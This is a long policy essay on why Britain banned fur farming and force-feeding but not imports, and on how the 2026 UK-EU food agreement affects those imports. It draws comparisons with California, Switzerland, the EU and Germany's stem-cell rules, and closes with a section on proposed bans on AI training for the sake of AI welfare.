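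Public morality might have been a stronger ground for banning imports. In 1986 the European Court of Justice decided that Britain could not keep out inflatable sex dolls from Germany on moral grounds, because British firms could lawfully make and sell similar goods. A government that relied on public morality had to prohibit making or marketing the goods at home as well. The ban on fur farming would have helped Britain meet this requirement, although ministers would have had to explain why British shops could still sell fur.

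No British government tried to stop fur and foie gras imports. Food Industry Network's *Labour to back down on foie gras and fur bans*, which reprints a Guardian report, states that EU members may not ban one another's products on animal welfare grounds. This overstates the law, which allows exceptions, but a government that relied on them would have risked a long court case.

The UK left the EU in January 2020, and EU trade rules stopped applying in Great Britain at the end of that year. Northern Ireland still follows EU rules on goods, which helps explain why Ruth Jones's bill would stop fur imports only into Great Britain.

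### Fur since 2021

Five months later, on 31 May 2021, Defra opened its four-week call for evidence on the fur market, acting for the Scottish and Welsh governments as well. Defra asked whether killing animals for fur was wrong, how large the trade was and how many jobs it supported. Unlike the 1997 consultation, the call for evidence did not cover how to bring in a ban, and it did not commit ministers to any action.

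Defra received 28,706 responses online. About 97 per cent of those from outside the fur trade agreed that it was wrong to kill animals for their fur, and 96 per cent rejected fur farming even under an assurance scheme. These figures do not measure public opinion, because anyone could respond, about 99 per cent of responses came from individuals, and animal welfare groups gave their supporters model answers to send. About a fifth of the individuals and groups outside the trade who gave a location lived outside the UK. Only 49 fur-trade organisations took part, and most of those that gave a location were also based abroad. A YouGov poll is a better guide, although a campaign group, Humane Society International, commissioned it in 2020. In that poll, 73 per cent supported a ban on selling fur.

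The responses also showed why a ban would be hard to draft. People use fur in shaving brushes, false eyelashes, paintbrushes, fishing flies and bearskin hats, and some religious groups traditionally wear it. A law would have to cover or exempt each of these uses. Supporters of the fur trade warned that restrictions would push sales onto unregulated websites or drive businesses out of Britain, and that a ban might disrupt trade with close allies. The warning about allies later proved the most relevant, at least for foie gras.

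A Conservative government planned to include import bans on fur and foie gras in an Animals Abroad Bill. It was set to drop them after several ministers objected, according to MRCVSonline's *Government set to drop ban on foie gras and fur imports*, which relays a BBC News report. The government never introduced the bill. The bill was the best chance either import ban has had, because Britain was outside the EU's trade rules and not yet negotiating to rejoin any of them.

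Since then the fur ban has depended mainly on Jones's private member's bill. Such bills get debating time on only a few Fridays a year, and a single MP can stop one that the House has not debated by calling out "object". A backbencher can overcome these obstacles if the government provides debating time or at least helps the bill in other ways. Jones reintroduced her bill in the 2026–27 session, but it had not become law when Britain concluded its agreement with the EU that November.

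In their animal welfare strategy of December 2025, Labour ministers instead promised to keep exploring concerns about the fur trade and ways to address them. On 26 March 2026, as part of that commitment, Defra published the responses to the call for evidence, which had closed almost five years earlier.

The government also published an opinion by its expert advisers, the Animal Welfare Committee, on the responsible sourcing of fur. Respect for Animals' *UK Government fur findings expose a cruel trade* reports that the committee found significant harm to animals in fur farming systems and weaknesses in certification. Inspectors announce some visits in advance, and outsiders have limited means of checking their work. The committee could not obtain meaningful evidence about how GOOD4FUR, a Chinese certification scheme, works in practice, even though China is an increasingly important source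 of imported fur. It also found that shoppers cannot always tell whether a garment contains real fur, fake fur or both.

Respect for Animals gave evidence to the committee and wants an import ban, so its account probably stresses the most critical findings. But the committee also heard from the British Fur Trade Association and the fashion companies Fendi and LVMH, and its members visited European fur farms. If the account is accurate, the committee's opinion weakens the case for certified fur as an alternative to a ban. The opinion does not commit ministers to a ban, as Respect for Animals acknowledges.

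The government also promised a working group on fur. Food Industry Network reported that David Bowles of the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, welcomed the group as a way to consider next steps but said the charity was "bitterly disappointed" that ministers had not banned the trade. After the agreement in November, he was still urging ministers to honour their commitments on animal welfare, and his statement mentioned no proposal from the group. Fur imports remained lawful. A backbench bill was before Parliament, and the working group had led to no announced change in the law.

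### The promise on foie gras

Farmers usually produce foie gras by pushing grain down a tube into a duck's or goose's throat until the liver swells to several times its normal size. No British statute mentions foie gras, but the Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it an offence to cause an animal unnecessary suffering or fail to meet its needs, and force-feeding does both. The law therefore prohibits the production method, unlike the fur Act, which prohibits farming animals for their fur. It would be lawful to produce foie gras from birds that fattened themselves, so customs officers enforcing an import ban might need proof of how each bird was fed.

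Boris Johnson's government promised to use its freedom outside the EU to ban foie gras, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb, which draws on a Financial Times report. Labour made its own promise during the 2024 election, when Steve Reed, soon to become environment secretary, said the party would "ban the commercial import of foie gras". This promise was not in Labour's manifesto, as Corbett notes in *UK unable to stop imports of ‘cruel’ foie gras*, though some reports call it a manifesto pledge.

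Most of the public agreed with Reed. Nearly nine in ten Britons oppose foie gras made by force-feeding, according to the campaign group Animal Equality (2025). That figure doesn't show how many would give up a trade agreement to keep foie gras out. Some businesses had already stopped selling it, including the London grocer Fortnum & Mason in 2021.

The December 2025 strategy left out the import ban. In April 2026 officials explained that the EU had made it a red line in trade talks, according to Nation.Cymru's *Disappointment as Labour drops plans to ban foie gras and fur imports* (2026). Ministers confirmed the decision only after concluding those talks. On 26 November the Prime Minister's spokesperson said that Britain would keep its ban on force-feeding but "cannot introduce measures to stop EU goods such as foie gras". Some newspapers abroad reported this as Britain lifting an import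 ban, though it had never had one.

### The agreement of November 2026

The talks started from the Common Understanding, a joint UK-EU statement made in May 2025. Britain would follow EU rules on food, animals and plants, subject to what the Food Standards Agency calls "a short list of limited exceptions". Under the statement, an exception must not lower standards below the EU's or harm the sale of EU animals and goods in Great Britain.

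Wildlife and Countryside Link, a coalition of conservation and animal charities, argued that the first condition would let Britain keep higher welfare standards because they would not fall below the EU's, as Switzerland had arranged in its own agreement. In February 2026 the House of Commons EFRA Committee, which scrutinises Defra, also urged a "Swiss-style carve out" for animal welfare. In its report, *UK EU agritrade making an SPS agreement work*, the committee asked the government to say urgently whether conditions on farms were part of the talks.

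These proposals would have protected stricter rules on British farms, but they might not have protected an import ban. A ban on foie gras would meet the first condition because it would raise standards above the EU's, but it would fail the second because its purpose is to stop the sale of French and Hungarian goods in Britain.

Britain and the EU concluded the agreement in Brussels on 20 November 2026. Sanitary and phytosanitary (SPS) rules protect people, animals and plants from disease and contamination. Article 3 of the European Commission's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom of Great Britain* also covers animal welfare and the production, processing and distribution of food, feed and animal by-products. The published text is a draft, which lawyers may still revise. It becomes final on signature and binding once both sides have completed their procedures. On 26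 November, the government introduced a bill to put the agreement into British law, according to Defra's *British SMEs hail government's EU food deal*, and the planned start is 1 March 2028.

Under dynamic alignment, Britain accepts current and future EU rules in these areas. When the EU changes a law on the list, the new rule is to apply in Britain at the same time. British officials can comment while the EU is drafting it, but Britain has no vote, and the EU's Court of Justice is the final authority on what EU law means. The British Agriculture Bureau's *EU-UK SPS Deal* (2026) points out that the rules bind British farmers even if they never export. England's separate system for gene-edited crops, for example, ends in July 2028, when new EU rules replace it.

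In return, exporters no longer need health certificates that cost up to £200 each, and border checks on meat, fish and dairy products end. Defra expects a gain of up to £5.1 billion a year by 2040, according to News Anyway's *UK and EU agree food trade deal to scrap export certificates* (2026). One Northumberland cattle exporter told Defra that her orders fell from about £1 million to £200,000 when the checks began. Defra chose her story to publicise the deal, but it shows why food businesses wanted one. Jones estimated that British fur imports were worth at most £40 million a year. That figure is not directly comparable with the £5.1 billion, but ministers were weighing the small trades in fur and foie gras against a very large trade in food.

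Britain did win one important exception on animal welfare, which lets it keep its ban on exporting livestock and horses for slaughter or fattening abroad. A charity quoted in Horse & Hound's *New UK-EU deal signed* calls this a "specially negotiated carve-out". The EU therefore accepted a British rule that restricts trade for the sake of animals. But the rule stops animals from leaving Britain and doesn't keep any EU product out of British shops, so it fits the conditions of May 2025, unlike a foie gras ban.

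| British measure | What it restricts | Position after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on fur farming and force-feeding | Farms in Britain | Force-feeding ban kept; nothing announced against the fur ban |
| Ban on live exports for slaughter or fattening | Animals leaving Britain | Kept as a negotiated exception |
| Proposed ban on foie gras imports | Goods entering Britain | Ruled out for EU goods |
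| Proposed ban on fur imports | Goods entering Britain | Unclear for EU goods |

The bans on production are safer because EU law allows them. The directive on farmed animals, which Britain will follow, sets minimum standards and lets each country apply stricter rules within its own territory. Several EU countries have used that freedom to ban fur farms.

New bans on British farming methods may still become harder to pass. According to Nation.Cymru's *RSPCA*, the RSPCA fears for the government's plans to end hen cages and farrowing crates, which confine sows while they give birth and nurse. Bowles still wants ministers to go ahead, which suggests he sees the problem as mainly political. An agreement that makes import gaps permanent strengthens the complaint about undercutting that Witherden took up, giving farmers a better argument against new production bans.

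### Whether the agreement covers fur coats

The RSPCA lists a ban on importing and selling fur among the plans that "may now be in doubt". Downing Street named only foie gras in its statement, and it is unclear whether "EU goods" includes clothing.

The SPS agreement may cover fur through its rules on animal by-products. EU law counts the skins of fur animals as by-products, and the UK Government's *SPS Agreement*, the official list of laws in scope, includes the by-products regulation, number 1069/2009. But that regulation exists mainly to prevent disease, and its detailed rules allow fur to be sold without further restriction once it has dried properly, so they probably affect raw pelts much more than finished coats.

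The other is animal welfare. The directive on farmed animals covers those kept for fur, but it regulates farms, not shops. The only law on the list whose title mentions fur is the EU's ban on trade in cat and dog fur. Its inclusion could mean that the two sides regard fur trade bans as part of animal welfare, in which case Britain might not be free to extend the ban to mink and fox on its own. But the list omits the EU's restrictions on seal products and on pelts from countries that use leg-hold traps, which suggests that the agreement covers the cat and dog fur ban but not the rest of the fur trade.

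The scope article and the list do not settle the question, and Angela Eagle, now the environment secretary, declined to answer it in March.

If the new agreement does not cover fur clothing, Britain's 2020 trade agreement with the EU would still apply. The 2020 agreement generally forbids import bans but, like World Trade Organization rules, allows exceptions for public morals. Britain could then defend a ban on fur imports by pointing out that it has closed its own fur farms.

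If fur clothing falls inside, Britain might still try to ban fur from outside the EU. This would achieve little if, as the fur trade claims, most British fur imports come from the EU. An Italian firm could also buy Chinese pelts and sell the finished coats to Britain as EU goods. A law that admitted Finnish mink but excluded Chinese mink kept in similar cages would also be hard to justify morally.

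### Did the production bans lead towards import bans?

Britain banned fur production more than 20 years ago and foie gras production almost as long ago, but it still allows imports of both. This gives some reason to doubt that a production ban prepares the way for an import ban.

The production bans gave campaigners an argument that ministers found hard to answer, and many respondents in 2021 used it. Governments of both main parties considered import bans. They probably would not have done so if Britain still had hundreds of mink farms.

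Even after the farms closed, import bans faced opposition from fur dealers and restaurants that wanted to sell the goods, from some ministers, and from the EU, which defended its producers. A production ban can also deprive campaigners of a possible ally. British pig farmers have a financial reason to support a ban on imported pork from sow stalls. Britain has no mink farmers or foie gras producers who would gain from an import ban, so animal welfare groups had to argue for one without industry support.

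Britain has closed similar gaps for other imports. Its law against importing dogs with cropped ears came 19 years after it banned ear cropping. In 2023 Parliament passed a ban on importing detached shark fins, some years after Britain had stopped its own fishing boats from cutting the fins off sharks. No large trading partner had made continued imports of either a condition of a deal worth billions. That may explain why these bans passed, though there are too few cases to be sure, and it fits the case of foie gras well. But the fur ban failed before the EU talks began, so objections within the government can be enough to stop an import ban.

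By waiting, Britain also missed a period of nearly six years, starting in January 2021, when no agreement of this kind prevented a ban. Parliament could in theory still pass one before March 2028, but a ban on EU foie gras would have to end when the new rules began, and passing it could endanger the agreement before then.

After that date, British campaigners will have to persuade the EU as well as their own government. The spokesperson said Britain would use its "ability to shape EU rules", but it has no vote on those rules, while France and other foie gras producers do. Campaigners may have better prospects on fur, since most EU countries have already banned fur farming, although the European Commission has delayed its own decision. If the EU banned fur sales through a law within the agreement's scope, dynamic alignment would require Britain to do the same.

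## Places that limited imports after banning production

Britain has banned fur farming and force-feeding but not imports of the resulting products. Some other places have extended similar rules to imports. California applies its standards for hens, pigs and calves to food sold in the state, wherever it was produced. Switzerland has passed a law against importing and selling cruelly produced fur, and the EU is still deciding what to do about fur. Germany allows imports of embryonic stem cells only if the cells existed before a fixed date.

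Pressure from producers may explain the difference. Farmers who must meet a stricter standard want their foreign rivals to meet it too, but a total ban leaves no domestic farmers to ask for import limits. If this explanation is right, import rules would often follow stricter standards and rarely follow outright bans.

### California's egg laws

In 2008, 63 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 2, a ballot initiative. It required farmers to give hens, veal calves and pregnant sows enough room to "turn around freely, lie down, stand up, and fully extend their limbs", according to IFT's *Animal welfare laws may lead to higher egg prices, lower production*. Farmers had until January 2015 to comply. The law applied only to farms in California, so shops there could still have sold eggs from caged hens in Iowa.

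In 2010 California's legislature passed AB 1437, which extended Proposition 2's standard to all eggs sold in the state and took effect on the same day as Proposition 2. Drovers' *Happy Hens, Fewer Eggs, Higher Prices*, an article in the farming press, says the legislature did this to protect the state's own farmers, and cites estimates that new cage-free housing cost $40 a hen. The reason given in AB 1437 was that eggs from stressed hens might carry salmonella, but an analysis prepared for legislators referred to levelling the playing field for Californian producers.

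Mullally and Lusk (2018), in *The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions on Egg Prices, Consumer Welfare*, used sixteen years of monthly data to forecast how many hens and eggs California would have had without the new rules. By July 2016 the state had about 35 per cent fewer of both than they forecast. Actual production fell from about 4.6 billion eggs in 2014 to under 3.5 billion in 2015, according to Iowa Farm Bureau's *Study finds higher egg prices from California law*.

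California's farmers began cutting their flocks before the deadline, while other states could still send eggs from any kind of cage, so the timing gives unusually direct evidence of displacement. Purdue University's *California animal welfare laws led to higher egg prices, lower production* (2017) reports that the number of eggs available in California did not change in this period, but more of them came from elsewhere. Imports therefore replaced almost all of the state's lost output. Other states did not necessarily add as many hens as California lost, since they may have diverted some of the eggs from other customers.

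Many of those imports stopped in January 2015 because not all farms in other states met the standard. Eggs became scarcer, and prices at first rose to about 33 per cent above what Mullally and Lusk estimated they would have been without the rules. The increase averaged 22 per cent from December 2014 to September 2016, but about 9 per cent in the last six months of that period, according to Lusk in *How Animal Welfare Laws Affect Egg Prices and Production*. Farms in other states had probably adapted by then. The early figures are harder to interpret because, according to Food Dive, a bird flu outbreak also pushed up egg prices nationwide in 2015.

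Lusk puts the continuing cost to shoppers at $2 or more a year per Californian household. The earlier *Putting the Chicken Before the Egg Price* (Malone and Lusk, 2016) estimated a much larger loss of $400 million to $850 million a year for the whole state, but it covered less of the period in which prices later fell.

California's hen numbers did not recover within 18 months of the sale rule taking effect. State regulators set the minimum space at 116 square inches a hen, compared with 67 in the egg industry's national guidelines. A farmer who kept the same cages would have had to remove about 42 per cent of the hens, so much of the fall in output may have come from farmers keeping fewer hens in each cage rather than from farms closing. Because the production and sale rules took effect on the same day, the study cannot show how much further output would have fallen if imports had stayed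 unrestricted.

A sale rule can also change farms less than it seems to. An egg company in another state could send California the eggs from hens that already had more room and sell its other eggs elsewhere, without improving any hen's life. The jump in prices suggests that there were too few such hens at first to meet all of California's demand.

### Pork and the Supreme Court

Proposition 2 also banned sow stalls, but this made little difference to pigs because California raises very few of them. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork, nearly all of it from farms outside the state. In 2018 voters approved a broader law, Proposition 12. It bars shops from selling eggs from caged hens, including liquid egg, which AB 1437 had left out. It also bars the sale of veal and uncooked cuts of pork from farms that do not meet its space rules, including 24 square feet for each breeding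 sow.

The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued, saying that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2 per cent and that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not unduly obstruct that trade.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court ruled against the producers. All nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its main practical effect is on businesses elsewhere. The producers had conceded that Proposition 12 treated farmers inside and outside California alike, so they could not accuse the state of protectionism. By five votes to four, the Court also rejected their claim that the law's burden on trade clearly outweighed its local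 benefits, though the majority disagreed on why. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, doubted that judges could weigh the producers' costs against the voters' moral concerns.

California's production rules helped it in court because they showed that it held outsiders to no stricter standards than its own farmers. Congress could still pass a law overriding Proposition 12.

California's pork rule fits poorly with the idea that producers drive import restrictions, because the state had too few pig farmers to matter much and campaigners put the proposal directly to voters.

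### Switzerland's fur rule

Swiss law does not forbid fur farming. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Ja zum Importverbot für tierquälerisch erzeugte Pelzprodukte (Pelz-Initiative)»* (2025), a government message to parliament, the country's welfare standards are too strict for anyone to farm fur there profitably. Shops sell imported fur instead. Campaigners estimate the imports at 350 tonnes a year, from about 1.5 million animals.

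For years the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, refused to ban imports on welfare grounds, except for seal products, and left the choice to shoppers. From March 2014 sellers had to tell customers where a fur came from and how the animal had lived or been caught. Many sellers ignored the rule, and warnings, tighter inspections and prosecutions made little difference. In the 2023–24 season inspectors found faults at 70 per cent of the shops they checked. The British fur trade proposes better labels instead of an import ban, but the Swiss record suggests that such a scheme needs much more than a legal duty to label.

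Campaigners had meanwhile begun collecting signatures for a popular initiative, which can force a national vote on changing the constitution. They handed in 113,474 valid signatures in December 2023. The Federal Council agreed with their aim but recommended a different law, partly because it thought a rule about fur did not belong in the constitution.

The Swiss Federal Council's *New declaration requirements for animal products create transparency for consumers* (2025) announced an import ban by ordinance, a rule the government can make without a new act of parliament. It took effect on 1 July 2025, with a two-year transition. The explanatory notes, the Swiss Federal Department of Home Affairs' *EDAV-DS und EDAV-EU* (2025), describe how it works:

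- Fur counts as cruelly produced if the animal lived in a cage with a wire floor, or if a hunter caught it with a leg-hold trap, a snare or an underwater trap.
- Importers must show a certificate that the fur came from an approved producer. Inspectors visit each producer unannounced before approving it and once a year afterwards.
- Travellers may bring in fur for their own use, and people moving to Switzerland may bring their belongings.

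The second rule puts the burden of proof on importers, so a dealer who cannot show where a coat's fur came from cannot import the coat.

Trade law shaped the definition of cruelty. The initiative would have banned imports of fur produced in ways that break Swiss law. The Federal Council thought this would conflict with a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that encourages countries to base product rules on international standards, so it used the welfare principles of the World Organisation for Animal Health, which include freedom from pain and fear. It also relied on the WTO exception for public morals, which requires a government to show that no milder measure would work, and the failure of the labels provided evidence of this.

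The compromise left a smaller import gap. The government decided that traps which kill an animal instantly are not cruel, so fur from animals caught in them may still enter. In its response *Fur import ban and declaration obligation animal foodstuffs* (2025), the Swiss animal law foundation Tier im Recht points out that hunters in Switzerland may not use such traps, and says the traps often fail to kill at once and can catch the wrong species.

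Parliament then turned the ban into a statute and extended it to transit and to trade within Switzerland, so officials can also inspect shops and seize illegal fur. The upper house passed it by 43 votes to 1 in September 2026, according to Watson's *Parlament will Handel mit Quäl-Pelzen den Riegel schieben*. The main dispute was over who should certify the fur. SwissFur, the trade body, had welcomed the bill and asked the government to recognise the industry's Furmark label. SRF's *Debatte um Pelz-Initiative* reports that the Green politician Kilian Baumann objected that this would let the industry police itself. The upper house voted 40 to 2 to leave the task with the federal veterinary office.

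Parliament adopted the final text in October. Blick's *L'interdiction de la fourrure pourrait s'appliquer en 2029* reports that the campaigners have withdrawn their initiative on condition that the law takes effect. The campaigners expect commercial imports of cruelly produced fur to end in June 2029, about two years later than first planned in the ordinance, if the veterinary office keeps its draft certification rules.

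Foreign producers tried to stop the ban. Tom Tiffany, a congressman from Wisconsin, America's leading fur state, wrote to the Swiss ambassador that the ban would endanger dozens of family farms. Mark Oaten of the International Fur Federation warned that it could cool relations with the United States, which was then negotiating with Switzerland over tariffs. He also disputed the evidence against wire floors, saying that animals on straw would lie in their own droppings. Switzerland went ahead with the ban. Watson's *Die Schweiz will den Import von Pelz verschärfen* notes that only a small fraction of the country's fur imports came from the United States.

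The EU, a more important partner, agreed in talks that ended in December 2024 to exempt the Swiss fur import ban from dynamic alignment. Once the new agreement takes effect, the ban can therefore stay in place even if the EU decides against one of its own. Britain's 2026 agreement rules out a comparable ban on EU foie gras. Timing may help explain the difference for fur. The Swiss government ordered work on its ban in April 2023 and published a draft law before the talks ended, whereas Britain had only a backbencher's bill.

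The government expects the ban to do little for animals worldwide, because Switzerland's share of the fur market is modest. If the campaigners' figure is right and all that fur fails the test, the illustrative elasticities used earlier imply that about 1.2 million fewer animals a year would live on fur farms. The reduction could be smaller, because some of the fur comes from trapped animals and some farms may switch to better housing to keep their Swiss customers.

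### Why Switzerland still imports foie gras

Switzerland banned force-feeding more than 40 years ago and has no foie gras producers. Alliance Animale Suisse, the group behind the fur initiative, also launched an initiative to ban foie gras imports and submitted it the same year. Parliament responded very differently to this one, with both chambers backing a law that relies on labels telling shoppers that the birds suffered. The law also requires officials to report on imports every five years and propose ways to reduce them if they haven't fallen.

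Switzerland has imported about 180 to 260 tonnes of foie gras a year, according to Watson's *Parlament zimmert Gegenvorschlag zu Stopfleber-Initiative*, and many people in the French-speaking part of the country eat it at celebrations. Several members of parliament said that an import ban would violate the free trade agreement with the EU. Hannes Germann, who opposed even the milder law, told the upper house that Switzerland was not a "global food court" for judging what other countries eat.

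Neither fur nor foie gras had Swiss farmers who wanted protection, so pressure from domestic producers cannot explain why parliament treated the two products differently. Labelling had already failed for fur, while foie gras sellers have until July 2027 to start labelling. Campaigners say more than half of Switzerland's imported fur comes from China, so banning it offends the EU less than banning foie gras would. Fur also seems to have few defenders among Swiss voters. In a 2024 Watson poll, 89 per cent supported the fur initiative or leaned towards it.

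### The European Union's undecided fur ban

More than 20 EU countries have banned fur farming, partly banned it or regulated it strictly, according to The Brussels Times. Each must still generally let in fur from the others. The citizens' initiative Fur Free Europe calls for an EU-wide ban on both fur farming and the sale of farmed fur. It gathered about 1.5 million signatures, but unlike a Swiss initiative, it cannot force a vote. It only requires the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to consider the proposal and reply.

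The Commission promised a decision by March 2026 and missed the date. A leaked document seen by Politico called welfare rules for each species the "most appropriate follow-up" and cited the cost of a ban to the regions that still produce fur. Denmark, Finland, Greece and Spain reportedly opposed a ban.

In September members of the European Parliament from across the political spectrum sent letters urging the Commission to propose a ban on fur farming, but it had still announced nothing, according to Euractiv's *Des députés européens montent au créneau pour faire interdire les élevages* (2026). The Commission had also promised in 2021 that by the end of 2023 it would propose phasing out farm cages, and did not. On 25 November the EU's General Court ordered it to publish a new timetable, according to the Romanian report *UE vrea să interzică creșterea animalelor în cuști* ("The EU wants to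 ban keeping animals in cages"). The ruling is of limited help to fur campaigners, because the duty to publish one lasts only while the Commission still intends to act, and it has never promised to ban fur.

In 2025 the EU added American mink to its list of invasive species, which will make keeping them illegal from August 2027 unless a country gets an exemption. Denmark sought one, but the government elected in June 2026 dropped the request. Denmark's last seven mink farms, which hold about 15,000 animals, must close by August 2029, according to UA.News' *Denmark to end mink breeding by August 2029*, which relays BBC News. The invasive species rules cover live animals but not pelts, so they could end mink farming in much of the EU while leaving imports of mink fur lawful.

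Businesses that use fur have an interest in keeping imports lawful. In July 2026 EU governments exempted some processed Russian sable from their sanctions because certain European producers depended on it. In October the European Parliament called for restoring the ban, according to Fakti.bg's *Christian Vigenin*.

### Germany's cut-off date for stem cells

Embryonic stem cells are valuable for medical research because they can turn into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them usually destroys a human embryo a few days old. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 forbids this, but it did not cover cells already extracted abroad. In 2000 the neuroscientist Oliver Brüstle applied for public funding to work with imported cells, and the legislature had to decide whether to restrict such imports.

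Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 banned imports of embryonic stem cells in general but let researchers apply for permission to use cells that a foreign laboratory had obtained before 1 January 2002. The cells had to come from embryos that were left over from fertility treatment and donated without payment. The research also had to serve an important purpose that other methods could not achieve. One stated aim of the act was to prevent German demand from causing the destruction of embryos abroad.

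The fixed date achieves this because no cells produced now can meet it. In the displacement formula, the supply of eligible cells has an elasticity of zero, so German demand can raise their price but not the number of embryos destroyed. The rule suits stem cells because a single line, a population grown from one embryo, can multiply in the laboratory for years and supply many researchers. A similar rule for eggs would be useless because the eligible eggs would soon run out. For fur, it would allow trade only in old coats, which is close to what Ruth Jones's bill proposes.

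The rule keeps German researchers from causing more embryos to be destroyed, but it doesn't answer the moral objection that they still benefit from the earlier destruction of embryos, which German law treats as a crime.

Researchers soon found the cutoff date too restrictive. Only about 20 of the older lines were readily available, and laboratories had grown many of them with mouse cells, which could contaminate them. Meanwhile, scientists abroad had produced several hundred newer lines. Germany's main research funding body asked parliament to abolish the cutoff date, while opponents of the research wanted to keep it unchanged or ban imports completely. In April 2008 the Bundestag voted by 346 to 228 to move the date to 1 May 2007.

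The new date was nearly a year before the vote, so no laboratory could destroy embryos to meet it. But if foreign laboratories believe Germany will keep moving the date, they may produce new lines in the hope of selling them to Germans later, as critics argued in 2008. Germany has not moved the date since, so this expectation is probably weak.

### Did surviving producers make the difference?

| Case | Producers left at home? | Wider rule | Fits the explanation? |
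|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs, California | Yes | Sale rule | Yes |
| Pork, California | Very few | Sale rule | No |
| Fur, Switzerland | No farms, some hunters | Import and trade ban | No |
| Foie gras, Switzerland | None | Labels | Yes |
| Stem cells, Germany | None | Imports of old lines only | No |
| Fur and foie gras, Britain | None | None | Yes |
| Pork and eggs, Britain | Yes | None | No |

The California egg case fits best, because the legislature acted partly to protect farmers who had to meet a costly standard. The British fur and foie gras cases and the Swiss foie gras case also fit, but only in that there were no domestic producers and no import ban followed. Other obstacles, such as European trade law, could explain the lack of import bans equally well.

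The Swiss fur ban shows that a country can close its market without an industry to protect. Swiss hunters sell a little fur, but they did not lead the campaign. The hunting association, SwissFur and the farmers' union asked for the rules to cover only foreign fur, according to the consultation summary in the Swiss Federal Department of Home Affairs' *Indirekter Gegenvorschlag zur Volksinitiative «Ja zum Importverbot für tierquälerisch erzeugte Pelzprodukte (Pelz-Initiative)»* (2025). Such rules would have helped domestic producers by exempting them from a standard their foreign rivals had to meet. They would also have weakened Switzerland's defence under trade law, which depends on treating domestic and foreign goods alike.

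British pig farmers failed to win limits on imports, first because EU law prevented them and later because governments prioritised trade with Europe. Support from producers seems to help when a government is legally free to act, but it is not essential.

An explanation based on direct votes fits several of the cases better. Campaigners in California and Switzerland could take a proposal to the public if politicians refused it, and the wider rules on pork and fur came from such campaigns. Britain has no equivalent, and the EU's citizens' initiative is much weaker. But Germany restricted imports through an ordinary act of parliament. The threat of a vote also does not guarantee an import ban, since the Swiss foie gras initiative has so far won only labels and monitoring.

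The EU's decision on fur could provide a better test. If it chooses stricter welfare rules, the surviving farms will have to pay for better housing, and so will have a reason to demand that Chinese fur meet the same rules. They may not agree on what to demand. Euractiv's *L'industrie de la fourrure se fracture* reports that one large producer, Van Ansem, is setting up its own auction house after a dispute over access to the industry's welfare label. If the EU bans fur farming but leaves sales lawful, no EU fur farmers will be left to make that demand, and the remaining furriers will want imports to continue.

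## Banning harmful AI training while buying models trained abroad

No country or US state appears to restrict AI training for the sake of the AI. Training uses data and feedback to set a model's internal numbers, called weights. Some philosophers argue that training could harm the system it produces, and a few want governments to ban the riskiest kinds. If a country did ban them but let people keep using models trained that way abroad, it would have the same gap as Britain, which bans fur farming but allows fur imports.

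### Proposals to protect AI systems

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks creating them. Nobody can calculate the risk yet, because there is no good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that would apply to machines as well as animals. Since the harm could be enormous and irreversible, he thinks it is unethical to take that risk. Governments could lift the ban early or extend it as scientists learned more. He has separately urged the European Union to ban such research on its own territory while it seeks wider agreements. That would be a production ban, like Britain's ban on fur farming.

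*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) proposes a narrower moratorium, also until 2050, on research explicitly aimed at building conscious AI. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) instead proposes that AI developers agree among themselves to build only systems that cannot be conscious, so that neither training nor use could hurt the systems.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that some AI systems might realistically be conscious, or matter morally for other reasons, in the near future. It asks AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies, but does not call for a ban on training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has since begun drafting policies on "model welfare" and plans to forbid users from being repeatedly cruel to its models, according to *Is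 AI conscious?* (2026), a news report citing the BBC. The planned rule would apply to users of finished models and would not restrict how Anthropic trains them.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case for a ban rests on a category error. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) points out that research could produce better tests for consciousness during training and show developers how to train systems with less suffering. Banning the research might therefore delay the knowledge that would make a ban unnecessary. Metzinger, however, warns that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be what first creates it.

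### The dispute over whether models can suffer

Experts disagree about whether any AI model can suffer, now or in the future. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* explains that this is partly because they disagree about what consciousness is. According to one popular theory, consciousness depends on the computations a system carries out, so a computer could be conscious. Other experts think only living things can be conscious.

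People who take the possibility seriously cite research on models' internal states. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes fast-growing evidence of welfare-like states that affect how a model behaves. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Anthropic's researchers reported emotion-like representations in their own model in April 2026, but cautioned that the finding does not show whether the model feels anything. The article also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

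Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks treating AI as conscious could be catastrophic because it could make the systems harder to control. Even Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, thinks the most immediate risk is that many people will wrongly believe AI systems are conscious.

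A legislature could act without settling the dispute, since governments often guard against unlikely harms. But the uncertainty weakens the comparison with fur, because nobody in the British debates doubted that a mink can suffer.

### What American states have done instead

American state legislators have mostly tried to rule out AI rights. Since 2022, members in 12 states have introduced bills that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that they are not conscious, or both. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such bills. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which gives these figures, mentions laws to protect AI welfare only as a future possibility.

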